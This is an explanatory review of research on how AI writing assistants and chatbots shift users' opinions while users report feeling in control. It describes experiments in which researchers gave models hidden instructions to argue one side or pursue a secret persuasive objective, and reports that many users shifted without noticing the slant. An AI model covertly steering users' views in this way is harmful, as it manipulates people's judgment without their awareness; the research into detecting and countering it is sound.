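# Self-Reported Autonomy and the Measured Influence of AI on Users' Judgments

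## What people report about their own decisions and what experiments measure

Perceived autonomy is a person's report that a decision, a view or a piece of text was their own and under their control. Researchers who study AI writing assistants and chatbots usually collect it with a rating scale at the end of a task. They can also measure influence by randomly giving some people an AI system and withholding it from others, then comparing the two groups' answers. People often say that they made up their own minds even though, as a group, they shifted toward what the system suggested. This mismatch matters to anyone who builds or regulates such tools, because users' own reports are the easiest evidence to collect that a tool leaves their judgment alone.

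Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece on what social media does to society. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model, had offered to continue their text whenever they stopped typing for about two seconds. It used an opinionated model, which is one that researchers have set up to produce text for one side of a question more often than the other. One participant, P2, started out neutral and came to trust the suggestions enough to accept some without reading them to the end. Watching a replay of the session, P2 saw that the text was no longer neutral and "was fine with it". P2 said that there had been no pressure and that it was always possible to take a sentence back, adding, "I have my free will, I hope."

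P2 may be right about all of this, but an interview can't show what P2 would have written alone.

### Feeling in control, noticing a slant, feeling moved, being moved

Studies often fail to distinguish four things about someone like P2: whether they felt in control, noticed that the suggestions favored one side, believed the suggestions had changed their mind, and actually changed their mind because of them.

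Most perceived-autonomy scales measure people's sense of control. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 46 people write argumentative essays with an AI's help and then rate statements from 1 to 7, including "I had full control over the writing content" and "The writing outcome aligned with my intention and plan". Someone could agree with the second statement even if the AI had changed their plan. P15, another of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed, had meant to write mostly about the good side of social media but ended up accepting critical suggestions. P15's plan had changed by then, so P15 could truthfully have agreed that the outcome matched it. The ratings in Qin and colleagues' study differed between two versions of the assistant. People whose assistant drew only on passages they had highlighted themselves reported less autonomy and also revised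 the AI's text less. These findings are evidence about reliance on AI text, but neither version was designed to push users toward a side.

Measuring bias awareness, or whether people notice a slant, requires a different question. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate the statement "The writing assistant's suggestions were reasonable and balanced" on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Someone who disagrees has presumably noticed the slant. However, the statement combines two judgments that can differ, as P15's comment shows: "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong!" A person who thinks this finds the suggestions reasonable but hardly balanced, and can give only one answer for both.

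Jakesch and colleagues measured perceived influence, a person's report of how far a system changed their view or decision, with the statement "The writing assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument." When the interviewers asked P7 a similar question, P7 said no, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions." Rejecting some suggestions shows that P7 had control over which ones to use, but it is weak evidence about whether the accepted suggestions, or even the rejected ones, influenced P7. Other interviewees did report an effect. P1 said that a suggestion "kinda convinced me that the cons are more".

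People can also notice a slant in an AI's suggestions without resisting it, or resist it and still be affected. P5 noticed early on how positive the suggestions were, found them annoying, and wrote a more negative text in response. The assistant still influenced that text by giving P5 points to argue against.

P1 reported having been convinced, and P7 reported not having been influenced. Both were guessing what they would have thought without the assistant, so either report could be right or wrong.

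### What random assignment can measure

Jakesch and colleagues measured an AI assistant's influence on groups of people, though they could not determine its effect on any single person. They randomly assigned 1,506 people in the United States to write about social media under one of three conditions: 507 wrote without help, 508 had an assistant that generated arguments that social media is good for society, and 491 had one that generated arguments for the opposite view. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including prior opinions, patience and traits nobody recorded. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to the assistant, and this difference is the measured influence. Afterwards everyone answered the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" Of those who had used the favourable assistant,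 45% said yes, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

The comparison cannot show which participants changed their answers because of the assistant. Each participant has two possible answers, one with the assistant and one without, and the experiment reveals only one of them. Taken at face value, a ten-point gap among 100 people could mean that the assistant won over ten and had no effect on the other 90, or that it won over 25 and put off 15. The number won over could be anywhere from 10 to 45, with up to 35 people moving the other way. Some movement away from the assistant's position is quite plausible, since P5 and another interviewee both described wanting to push back. Splitting the sample by age or politics gives averages for smaller groups but still doesn't identify the individuals who changed their answers.

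Asking each person for their opinion before and after only partly solves this problem. Writing five sentences on a topic can itself change someone's mind, so a change in one person's opinion may not come from the assistant. Stating a view in advance may also commit people to it, so Jakesch and colleagues instead asked participants at the end what they had believed at the start. These recollections also differed between the groups, by 14% of a standard deviation, although random assignment had made the groups alike at the outset. The assistant had apparently changed some people's memory of their old opinion as well as their current opinion.

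Researchers usually express the size of a group difference as Cohen's d: the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average. Jakesch and colleagues had independent judges label the sentences people wrote, and scored a sentence as −1 if it argued that social media is bad, 1 if good, and 0 if both or neither. The average post in each assisted group differed from the average unassisted post by 0.29 points, with a standard deviation of 0.58, so

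d = 0.29 / 0.58 = 0.5.

Jakesch and colleagues call this a large effect, but it is medium by the rule of thumb of Jacob Cohen, the statistician who proposed the measure. For the opinion question, the favourable assistant produced a d of 0.22. If opinions followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had the assistant would hold a more favourable view than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. This is a modest effect on any one person, but it could still matter a good deal across millions of users.

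A 95% confidence interval shows how much chance could have distorted an estimate. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed the interval the same way each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true difference. The interval for the 0.29-point difference in writing is narrow, from 0.25 to 0.33. For the ten-point gap in survey answers, the standard formula gives roughly 4 to 16 points, so the direction of the gap is fairly certain but its size is much less certain. The interval accounts only for chance, so a badly worded question or an unusual sample can mislead just as much when the interval is narrow.

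The 45% figure is also self-reported, so the evidence does not simply compare what people say with what they do. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two later experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, that also relied on a survey after the writing task, with 2,582 participants. The questions covered issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Even the labelled sentences are an imperfect measure of belief, since a writer in a hurry may accept a sentence without being persuaded by it.

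These experiments still rely on what participants say, so their strength comes from comparing groups. Participants need only say whether they think social media is good for society, and researchers can then work out the assistant's effect by comparing those who used it with those who wrote alone. If participants are instead asked whether the assistant changed their thinking, they have to work out its effect themselves, without knowing what they would have thought had they written alone. The comparison can still mislead if people give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Jakesch and colleagues asked the key question some time after the writing, and when they asked participants what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. A wish to please the experimenter is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the groups, though it may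 have influenced some participants.

Even in a randomised experiment, not every rating measures influence. Qin and colleagues randomly assigned people to conditions and compared their autonomy scores, which showed how a design feature changes the feeling of autonomy. Such an experiment could find identical feelings of control in two groups whose opinions had moved in opposite directions.

### What it would mean to lose autonomy

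Even if the assistant did influence P2, philosophers disagree on how to decide whether P2 lost any autonomy as a result. John Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from the idea of governing oneself, which requires a person to be competent to reason and control themselves, and to act on desires and values that are in some sense their own. Most of the argument is about what "their own" means.

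Harry Frankfurt's answer was that people govern themselves when they endorse the desires that move them. People have desires, and they also have desires about which of those should move them. An addict who wishes the craving had no power over him does not govern himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) sets out the strictest version of the view, on which an addict who has no objection to the craving does govern himself, regardless of how he came to feel that way. Frankfurt was mainly concerned with motives, but his test can easily be applied to opinions too. P2 passes it, because being fine with the result is an endorsement. In a 1971 passage reproduced in course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt also wrote that people feel they lack this freedom when their will and their wishes conflict, or when they are aware that the two agree only by "happy chance".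 The second case requires awareness, and nobody had yet told P2 how the researchers had set up the assistant.

The standard objection is that whatever shaped the desire may also have shaped the endorsement. Checking the endorsement against a still higher attitude raises the same problem for that attitude. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin (1981) tried to meet this objection by adding a condition on how the endorsement comes about. Dworkin argued that a person is autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them, and when that identification does not come about in ways that make it "in some way alien to the individual". Vice (1999) quotes this phrase in *Personal Autonomy* and then argues that Dworkin's conditions are still too weak.

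In Christman's own 1991 proposal, whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it formed. Roughly, it is theirs if they did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it, provided that nothing was disabling their capacity to reflect. For P2, the question is whether they would have objected on learning that the assistant was there to argue one side. The interviews cannot settle this, because Bhat and colleagues disclosed the slant only after each interview.

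Other philosophers, including Susan Wolf, and John Martin Fischer with Mark Ravizza, argue that people govern themselves only if their motives, or the processes behind them, would respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against. P15 has a decent claim to meet this standard, having accepted the critical suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because these are real problems. But the assistant's suggestions were one-sided, and P15 might have reached a different conclusion after equally fluent suggestions about the benefits. Critics of this approach cite Othello as someone who was too jealous to weigh the evidence of his wife's innocence but still governed his own actions.

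Psychologists often use "autonomy" in a narrower sense. In Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, it is one of three basic psychological needs, along with competence and relatedness. People act autonomously when they feel that they are acting willingly and not under pressure. This differs from independence, since someone can willingly rely on a doctor or a friend for advice. A rating scale is a sensible way to measure autonomy in this sense, because it is an experience. Self-reports also count for much on the endorsement view. They count for less on Christman's view and the reasons view, because autonomy then depends on facts about a process that the person may never have seen.

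On most of these accounts, influence does not by itself undermine autonomy. The exceptions are some that deny we govern anything determined by prior causes. Everything people do is a response to circumstances they did not choose, and a good argument influences people as surely as a trick does. A reader who changes their mind because of a sound point they had overlooked has used their judgment, but an experiment would still record the change as influence.

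Jakesch and colleagues took seriously the possibility that some suggestions simply reminded people of benefits or harms they had not considered. They doubted that this was the whole explanation, partly because the slant appeared from the first sentence people wrote and did not build up as it would if arguments were gradually persuading them, and partly because most participants seemed unaware of it. The timing is some evidence for their view. The lack of awareness is weaker evidence, since a person can accept a good argument without noticing that all the good arguments on offer support the same side. Jakesch and colleagues also considered explanations that depend less on reasons, such as people inferring their opinion from the sentences they had just agreed to write. The size of the shift does not distinguish between these explanations.

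An experiment can therefore find influence without establishing a loss of autonomy, and users may be content even when they have lost it. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) make the second point in *Situating Vulnerability*, in an ethical argument about chatbots that speak as if they cared. Someone who has gradually handed their judgment to a system may be entirely satisfied, so Xu and colleagues do not accept surface consent as evidence of autonomy. They would look at how the person reached the decision: whether alternatives were really available, whether the reasons were the person's own, and whether disagreement was possible. They offer no data, but their questions fit what designers usually hope for from a judgment-preserving design, an interface meant to help users without steering them to conclusions they would not otherwise have reached on the reasons available. Such an interface may change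 minds, but only through reasons that users could weigh against the other side's.

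## Experiments with opinionated writing assistants

Before Jakesch and colleagues ran their social media experiment, researchers had found that biased text suggestions could affect film and restaurant reviews, but didn't know whether they could also change people's views on public issues. Jakesch and colleagues were looking for what they called latent persuasion, in which a language model shifts opinions by making some views easier to express than others. Unlike ordinary persuasion, this can happen without anyone trying to win over an audience, because a model can lean to one side by accident without its developers knowing. The effect resembles that of a default setting, such as a pre-ticked box on a form, except that people can't see the arguments that a model rarely produces.

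### The 2023 experiment

Participants saw a mock-up of a Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society and had to reply in at least five sentences. About a second and a half after they stopped typing, a suggested continuation began to appear in grey, letter by letter, as if a co-author were typing it. They could accept it one word at a time by pressing the tab key.

The researchers made GPT-3 take a side without retraining it. Their software placed a hidden instruction before the participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. With this instruction alone, the model continued in the participant's direction when the participant argued firmly for the opposite view, so the software inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported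 the intended side, compared with 62% of its suggestions for finishing a sentence the participant had started.

Five hundred judges labelled the 9,223 sentences in participants' posts. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, which normally compares odds rather than percentages. If they are odds ratios, the share of favourable sentences was about 44% with the favourable assistant, rather than the 57% given by multiplying 28% by 2.04.

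Paid participants have a reason to accept suggestions just to finish sooner, and some probably did. The effect on the text was 0.38 points, on the scale from −1 to 1, among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Haste can't be the whole explanation, since the slower writers' posts also leaned clearly toward the assistant's side. However, people chose how long to spend, so the slower writers may have differed in other ways, such as having more to say. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

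The assistant's topics also turned up in text that people composed themselves. Bhat and colleagues sorted the text from 1,291 of these sessions into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and global connections. The odds that a participant wrote about a topic were about four times as high if they had seen a suggestion on it, and the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. Participants' own choice of topics could explain part of this link, because the assistant continued whatever they had begun, so someone who brought up cyberbullying would tend to get suggestions about it. The comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and it showed that people with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone.

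An assistant's contribution may remain after editing, even when writers are satisfied with the result. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 writers each wrote a paragraph on a political proposition and then edited an AI-generated one until it reflected their opinion. The AI based its paragraph on the writer's own answers and was not assigned a side. Readers who did not know how each paragraph was written formed systematically different impressions of the two.

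Opinions shifted less than the writing did. They moved by d = 0.22 with the favourable assistant and by d = 0.19 in the other direction with the critical one. Jakesch and colleagues tested one topic in one session, with a model they deliberately made more one-sided than most real products. They also had no record of what people thought beforehand, and they couldn't separate the effect of writing with the assistant from the effect of reading its arguments.

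### The 2026 experiments

Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, addressed several of these gaps in two further experiments with Jakesch and most of the 2023 team. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about the use of standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone, a second had an assistant built on GPT-3.5 that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests, and a third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without help. Everyone then answered a survey that hid the question about standardised tests among questions on unrelated subjects.

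That question had a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 meaning "not sure". People who had used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the content of the arguments doesn't fully explain the assistant's effect.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about one of four issues: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now built on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the issue. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they did not have to rely on participants' memories of their earlier views. People with the assistant moved from their earlier positions toward the AI's. The control group did not, which makes it unlikely that writing about an issue was enough to produce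 the shift. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, that the opinions in the essays moved in the same direction.

The second experiment makes it much less likely that the result was a fluke of the social media topic or of GPT-3. But the two teams overlap heavily, so it is not an independent replication.

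### Were people unaware?

Researchers often summarise these results by saying that people didn't notice the influence. Bhat and colleagues, for example, write that such effects often occur "without writers' awareness". The phrase could mean that people didn't notice the slant in the suggestions or that they didn't notice a change in themselves, and the evidence for the first is much better.

Jakesch and colleagues split the answers to their two awareness questions according to whether the assistant had supported or opposed the participant's own view:

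| | Assistant supported the writer's view | Assistant opposed the writer's view |
|---|---|---|
| Did not find the suggestions "reasonable and balanced" | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant "inspired or changed my thinking and argument" | 34% | about 20% |

In the 2026 experiments, roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News. Dolan reports that most rejected the idea that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

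The researchers designed the suggestions to favour one side, so they could check participants' answers about balance against what the assistant had produced. On the whole, participants who called the suggestions balanced were wrong. Some may have seen only a few suggestions because they kept typing, and suggestions that completed a half-written sentence were less one-sided. Others may have been answering the "reasonable" half of the question. It is still hard to explain the answers of three-quarters of participants this way, and in the 2023 figures, people were worse at spotting a slant toward their own side.

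The answers about influence are harder to interpret, partly because the 2023 statement covers both whether the assistant inspired or changed the person's thinking and whether it inspired or changed their argument. P4, whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed, already agreed with the assistant that social media is harmful but said that, without it, "I probably would've given a different reason". P4 could truthfully agree with the statement because the argument had changed, or disagree because the opinion hadn't. This may be why people were more likely to report influence when the assistant agreed with them. They accepted more of its suggestions, so more of their argument came from it.

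The split by prior opinion is also flawed because it relies on people's recollections, which the assistant had shifted. Someone who changed their mind but remembered always holding the new view would be counted as a person whose original view the assistant supported.

### Why a majority can deny influence and be right

Suppose, though, that everyone understood the question and answered it honestly. Would a majority denying influence then have to be wrong, given that opinions moved by almost half a point on average? If nobody moves away from the assistant's position,

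average shift = share of people who moved × average distance they moved.

An average shift of almost half a point could mean that slightly fewer than 50 people in 100 moved by one point each. The other 50 or so could truthfully say that their opinion had not changed. If those who moved went two points, say from 2 to 4, about 25 people in 100 would be enough (0.25 × 2 = 0.5), and the other 75 could truthfully say the same.

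The same average shift could also result from everyone moving a little. A five-point scale can't show that one person has become slightly less sure about the death penalty, but if everyone does, some will change their answers. In that case, everyone who denied being influenced would be wrong. We can't tell which happened from the average shift and the number of denials.

The 2023 figures don't clearly show that participants underreported influence either. The share calling social media good for society rose from 35% to 45%, which could happen if as few as 10 people in 100 switched to that view. Between 20% and 34% of participants said that the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, so more people reported influence than the minimum needed to explain the rise. Their reports may still have been inaccurate, because the people who reported influence may not have been the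 ones who switched.

Suppose an assistant changed the minds of 25 people out of 100, and 25 of the 100 reported being influenced. If these are the same 25 people, the noticing rate (the share of influenced people who report influence) is 100%, and the false-report rate (the share of uninfluenced people who report influence) is zero. But if the reports came from 5 of the 25 influenced people and 20 of the 75 uninfluenced people, the noticing rate is 20% and the false-report rate is 27%. People who reported influence would then be slightly less likely to have been influenced than people who denied it. A survey that gives only the total would find 25% in both cases.

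Researchers can test whether people can tell when an assistant is steering them by giving some a biased assistant and others a neutral one. If they can, those with the biased one should report more influence. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, made this comparison at Brac University in Bangladesh. They had 123 undergraduates each write a career plan for a fictional student, whose name and pronouns were male in one version of the profile and female in the other. Some undergraduates wrote alone, some used a neutral assistant, and some used an assistant with hidden instructions to steer men and women toward stereotypical careers.

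The biased assistant affected the essays. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, counted the sentences that described the fictional student as independent, ambitious or successful. With the biased assistant, the share of such sentences was 24 percentage points higher in essays about men than in essays about women. The gap was 12 points among students who wrote alone and 3 points with the neutral assistant. In the biased group, 71% of essays recommended a job that matched the gender stereotype, compared with 39% in the neutral group.

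The two groups reported similar levels of influence from the AI. On a five-point scale, students with the biased assistant rated its influence on their career recommendation at 3.50 and on their writing style at 3.90. Students with the neutral assistant gave ratings of 3.71 and 4.07. Hossain and colleagues also asked how different the result would have been without AI, and the averages were 2.86 and 2.85. None of the 42 students with the biased assistant noticed anything unusual.

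These students acknowledged the AI's influence, rating its effect on their style at nearly four out of five, but they apparently couldn't tell a biased influence from an ordinary one. This is better evidence of unawareness than a count of denials, though it has limits. With about 40 students per group, chance could hide a real difference of about a third of a point in the expected direction. The questions covered how much the AI had influenced them but not in which direction, and a neutral assistant may affect an essay just as much as a biased one. Each student also wrote about only one person, and a suggestion that a particular woman might enjoy teaching looks suspicious only to someone who knows what the assistant suggested for a man with the same record.

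Other experiments on stereotypes have had mixed results. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Thiemo Wambsganss and others that found no gender bias passing from an assistant into German students' peer reviews, probably because the assistant's suggestions had no measurable bias. They also cite a 2026 study in which Connor Baumler and Hal Daumé III offered story writers words that went against gender stereotypes. The stories stayed stereotypical, so suggestions don't always shift writing in the direction they favor.

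### People who accepted nothing

In the first 2026 experiment, about 30% of participants accepted none of the assistant's words, but Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci took this as a sign that seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift attitudes. That would weaken a common reason for feeling unaffected, which is having turned the suggestions down.

But the people who accepted no suggestions selected themselves. About one in four participants in the 2023 experiment also accepted none, and people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer, so the refusers probably included many opponents. The control group must have contained similar people, but researchers can't identify them because that group received no suggestions. Comparing refusers with the whole control group therefore mixes the assistant's effect with whatever made them refuse. If refusers are mostly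 people who already disagree, the comparison will understate the effect. If they are mostly confident writers, and confident writers tend to like standardised tests, they will look persuaded even if the assistant had no effect on them.

The earlier opinions collected in the second experiment help with this, since researchers can compare each refuser's view with their former one. The group that read the list of arguments also helps, because researchers assigned people to it at random and none of them could accept a suggestion. Their opinions moved less than those of people who had the assistant. Reading the arguments may well have had some effect, but something about having them appear during the writing added to it.

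### How suggestions might change opinions

Williams-Ceci said that the experiments could not identify the cause, and offered three explanations from older psychology. New information is another possible explanation, though Jakesch and colleagues doubted it was the whole explanation. What people would notice depends on which explanation is right.

People can often report having learned something. P16 told Bhat and colleagues that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the suggestions. Someone like this may still not realise that the assistant never offered arguments for the other side. If new information explained all of the assistant's influence, the list of arguments should have influenced people about as much, unless they skimmed it, which is possible. Several interviewees found text at the cursor very hard to ignore, so people with the assistant may have taken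 in more.

According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people without a firm opinion work out what they think partly from what they have done. After writing five sentences in favour of standardised tests, they would conclude that they support the tests. They would sincerely deny that the assistant had changed their minds, because they would see the essay as evidence of an opinion they already had. This would also explain why people in the 2023 experiment misremembered their earlier views. The theory predicts little change in people with firm opinions.

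Another explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. People who had written something they didn't believe could relieve this discomfort by changing their stated opinion to match the essay. Williams-Ceci described this adjustment as conscious. If so, people would know that they had changed their answer, even if they attributed the change to the essay rather than the assistant. Under this explanation, the shift should be largest among people who disagreed with the assistant but accepted its text anyway.

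Biased scanning, the last of the three, means that after writing for one side, people mostly have that side's arguments in mind when they answer the survey. They could consider every suggestion fair and still judge the issue on a lopsided set of reasons, because they wouldn't be aware of the arguments that hadn't occurred to them. This could happen even to people who read the suggestions but accepted none. The effect should wear off as other arguments come back to mind, and asking people to list points for the other side before the survey ought to reduce it.

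Bhat and colleagues favour a related account, self-persuasion, in which people are influenced more by arguments they produce or elaborate themselves than by other people's arguments, especially when they feel free to choose. Their interviewees often accepted a general claim and supported it with examples from their own lives. If this account is right, feeling in control may contribute to the influence. A high score for perceived autonomy would then not show that a user's views were unaffected, and could even accompany a larger shift in them. Bhat and colleagues did not vary how free people felt, so this remains a hypothesis.

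### Whether warnings help

In the second 2026 experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that neither measure reduced the shift in attitudes. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci had expected that telling participants about the bias would protect them, as it should if people were influenced because they failed to notice it.

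The result suggests that being aware of an AI's bias is not enough to prevent its influence. Self-perception could explain this, since the essay still looks like the writer's own opinion after a warning. Biased scanning could too, since a warning doesn't supply the missing arguments. How far the result applies to warnings in general depends on how the tested ones were worded. Naaman described telling people that the AI would be, or had been, biased, while Science News compared the warning to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. Such a notice wouldn't tell people which way to correct their views.

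Williams-Ceci wondered whether a warning has to appear alongside the suggestions to be effective. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, an interface called DISARM labelled manipulative messages as they arrived, explained the tactic and named the objective it might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less toward the chatbot's objective than those of participants without the labels. In an earlier trial with 12 people, one participant said the labels gave a name to "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how."

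Even a general warning can make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people talked with a chatbot about a misconception they held. Without a warning, their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points among those first given a strong message that the AI was politically biased, and by 0.93 among those given a milder one.

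People who distrust a chatbot can discount its messages, but it may be harder to discount a paragraph they have just written, even if an assistant supplied half of it. This would explain why warnings worked with the chatbot but failed with writing assistants, but it is only a guess, because the experiments also differ in their topics, models and warnings. Less influence is also not always better. The chatbot in the political-bias experiment was arguing against misconceptions, and the warning left people holding on to them more firmly. Without a warning, 34.4% of people reversed their view, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning.

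### From paid essays to ordinary use

All of the writing experiments required people to write about the issue on which the assistant was set up to influence their views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let people choose their own topics, though with a chatbot and not a writing assistant. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters had a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

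At the end, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The shift was small partly because 40% of them never came across the subject. Another group had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their opinions by 0.49 points. That is close to the shift in the 2026 writing experiments, although the issues and survey questions were different. The writing experiments show how a biased assistant can influence someone who is writing about the issue, but they probably overstate its effect on a typical user over a few months.

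These experiments don't show how long the effect lasts. Velez and colleagues have some evidence from an earlier stage of their study, in which they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. People whose chatbot favoured social media became more positive about it than people whose chatbot gave a balanced account. The difference was 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later it was still 0.101.

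In this study, users' reports partly reflected the chatbots' attempts to persuade them. People with the secretly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. After the openly persuasive conversation, the difference was far larger, at 1.55 standard deviations. People also perceived more persuasive intent in the chatbots that persuaded more, whereas users of the writing assistants judged them "reasonable and balanced". The participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content, which could have made them more wary. It may also be easier to notice a chatbot that brings up basic income during a chat about household bills than an assistant that suggests a sentence about the death penalty in an essay on that topic.

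## Experiments with AI advice on moral dilemmas

Researchers can ask people what they would have decided without an AI system's advice, instead of asking whether it changed their thinking. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked this of people who had just read ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma. They had assigned the advice at random, so they could check the answers, at least for groups of people.

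On 14 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time and changing only the wording. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers on each side. A week later they recruited 1,851 US residents online and had each read one of these answers before judging a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge dilemma, someone can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger.

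The experiment had 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two named sources and three versions of each answer. Some participants read advice attributed to ChatGPT, while others read the same text attributed to "a moral advisor". Krügel and colleagues analysed only the answers of the 767 people who could afterwards identify both the source and the direction of their advice.

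The advice had a large effect in the bridge dilemma. According to a follow-up by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 63% of the people who read ChatGPT's case for the sacrifice said that pushing the stranger was right, compared with 25% of those who read its case against. When the researchers attributed the advice to the moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. The advice also shifted judgments in the switch dilemma, whichever source the researchers named.

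Krügel and colleagues describe the effect as almost the same whether or not people knew that a chatbot had written the advice, which is fair for the switch dilemma. In the bridge dilemma, however, the gap was 38 points when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT and 55 when it was attributed to the advisor, a difference that chance alone would produce about five times in 100. Knowing the source may have made people a little more cautious, but the advice clearly still influenced them.

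### Why the 80% figure settles little

Most participants (80%) said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 67% said the same of the other participants. Most (79%) considered themselves more ethical than the others.

The large majority in the first figure who denied that the advice had influenced them could be right, as with the writing assistants. Suppose that ChatGPT's advice on the bridge dilemma turned nobody against what it recommended. Then 25% of the people who read it approve of pushing even when advised against it, 37% disapprove even when advised in favor, and the remaining 38% follow whichever advice they get. Without advice, each of these followers would have one of the two views anyway. If equal numbers of people read each piece of advice, it would therefore have changed the answers of about half the followers, or 19% of all readers. The other 81% would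 have judged the same way without it.

So if all of these people had perfect insight into themselves, about 81% would have said yes. The close match with 80% is partly luck, because the reported figure combines both dilemmas and both sources, and more people would have changed their answers if some reacted against the advice. Still, the 80% figure alone is no reason to think that anyone underestimated the influence.

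We can't learn much from the other two percentages. The drop from 80% to 67% suggests that some people think others are easier to sway than they are themselves, and some of them may be right. As a group, the 79% who thought themselves more ethical probably overrated themselves, but a person can be more ethical than most and still take a chatbot's advice.

### Comparing the judgments people say they would have made

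The stronger evidence comes from combining each person's judgment with their answer to the counterfactual question, which shows how they say they would have judged without advice. Someone who approved of pushing is reporting a no-advice judgment of "right" if they said they would have judged the same, and "wrong" if they said they would have judged differently. Random assignment should make the groups alike, on average, in how they would really have judged without advice. If people can tell how they would have judged, their reported no-advice judgments should also be alike, apart from chance, whichever advice they read.

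The following numbers are invented. Imagine two groups of 100 people, and suppose that 40 in each would approve of pushing without any advice.

| Invented example | Advised that pushing is right | Advised that pushing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Would approve without advice | 40 | 40 |
| Approve after the advice | 60 | 20 |
| Say they would have approved without advice, if they know | 40 | 40 |
| Say they would have approved without advice, if they don't know | 60 | 20 |

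The advice changed 20 people's answers in each group. If those 20 people recognise this, they say they would have judged differently without the advice, and the reported no-advice judgments return to 40 in both groups. In the last row, 20 people in each group still say they would have judged differently, but 10 of them approved and 10 disapproved, so their answers cancel out and the gap of 40 points remains. In both cases 80% say they would have judged the same, so only a comparison between the groups can distinguish the two cases.

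In the real experiment, the judgments participants said they would have made without advice still differed according to the advice they received, in both dilemmas and with both sources. This difference was clearly smaller than the difference in their actual judgments only when the moral advisor gave advice on the bridge dilemma. Participants seem to have made some allowance for the advisor's influence in that case, but there was no sign that they did so for ChatGPT's influence.

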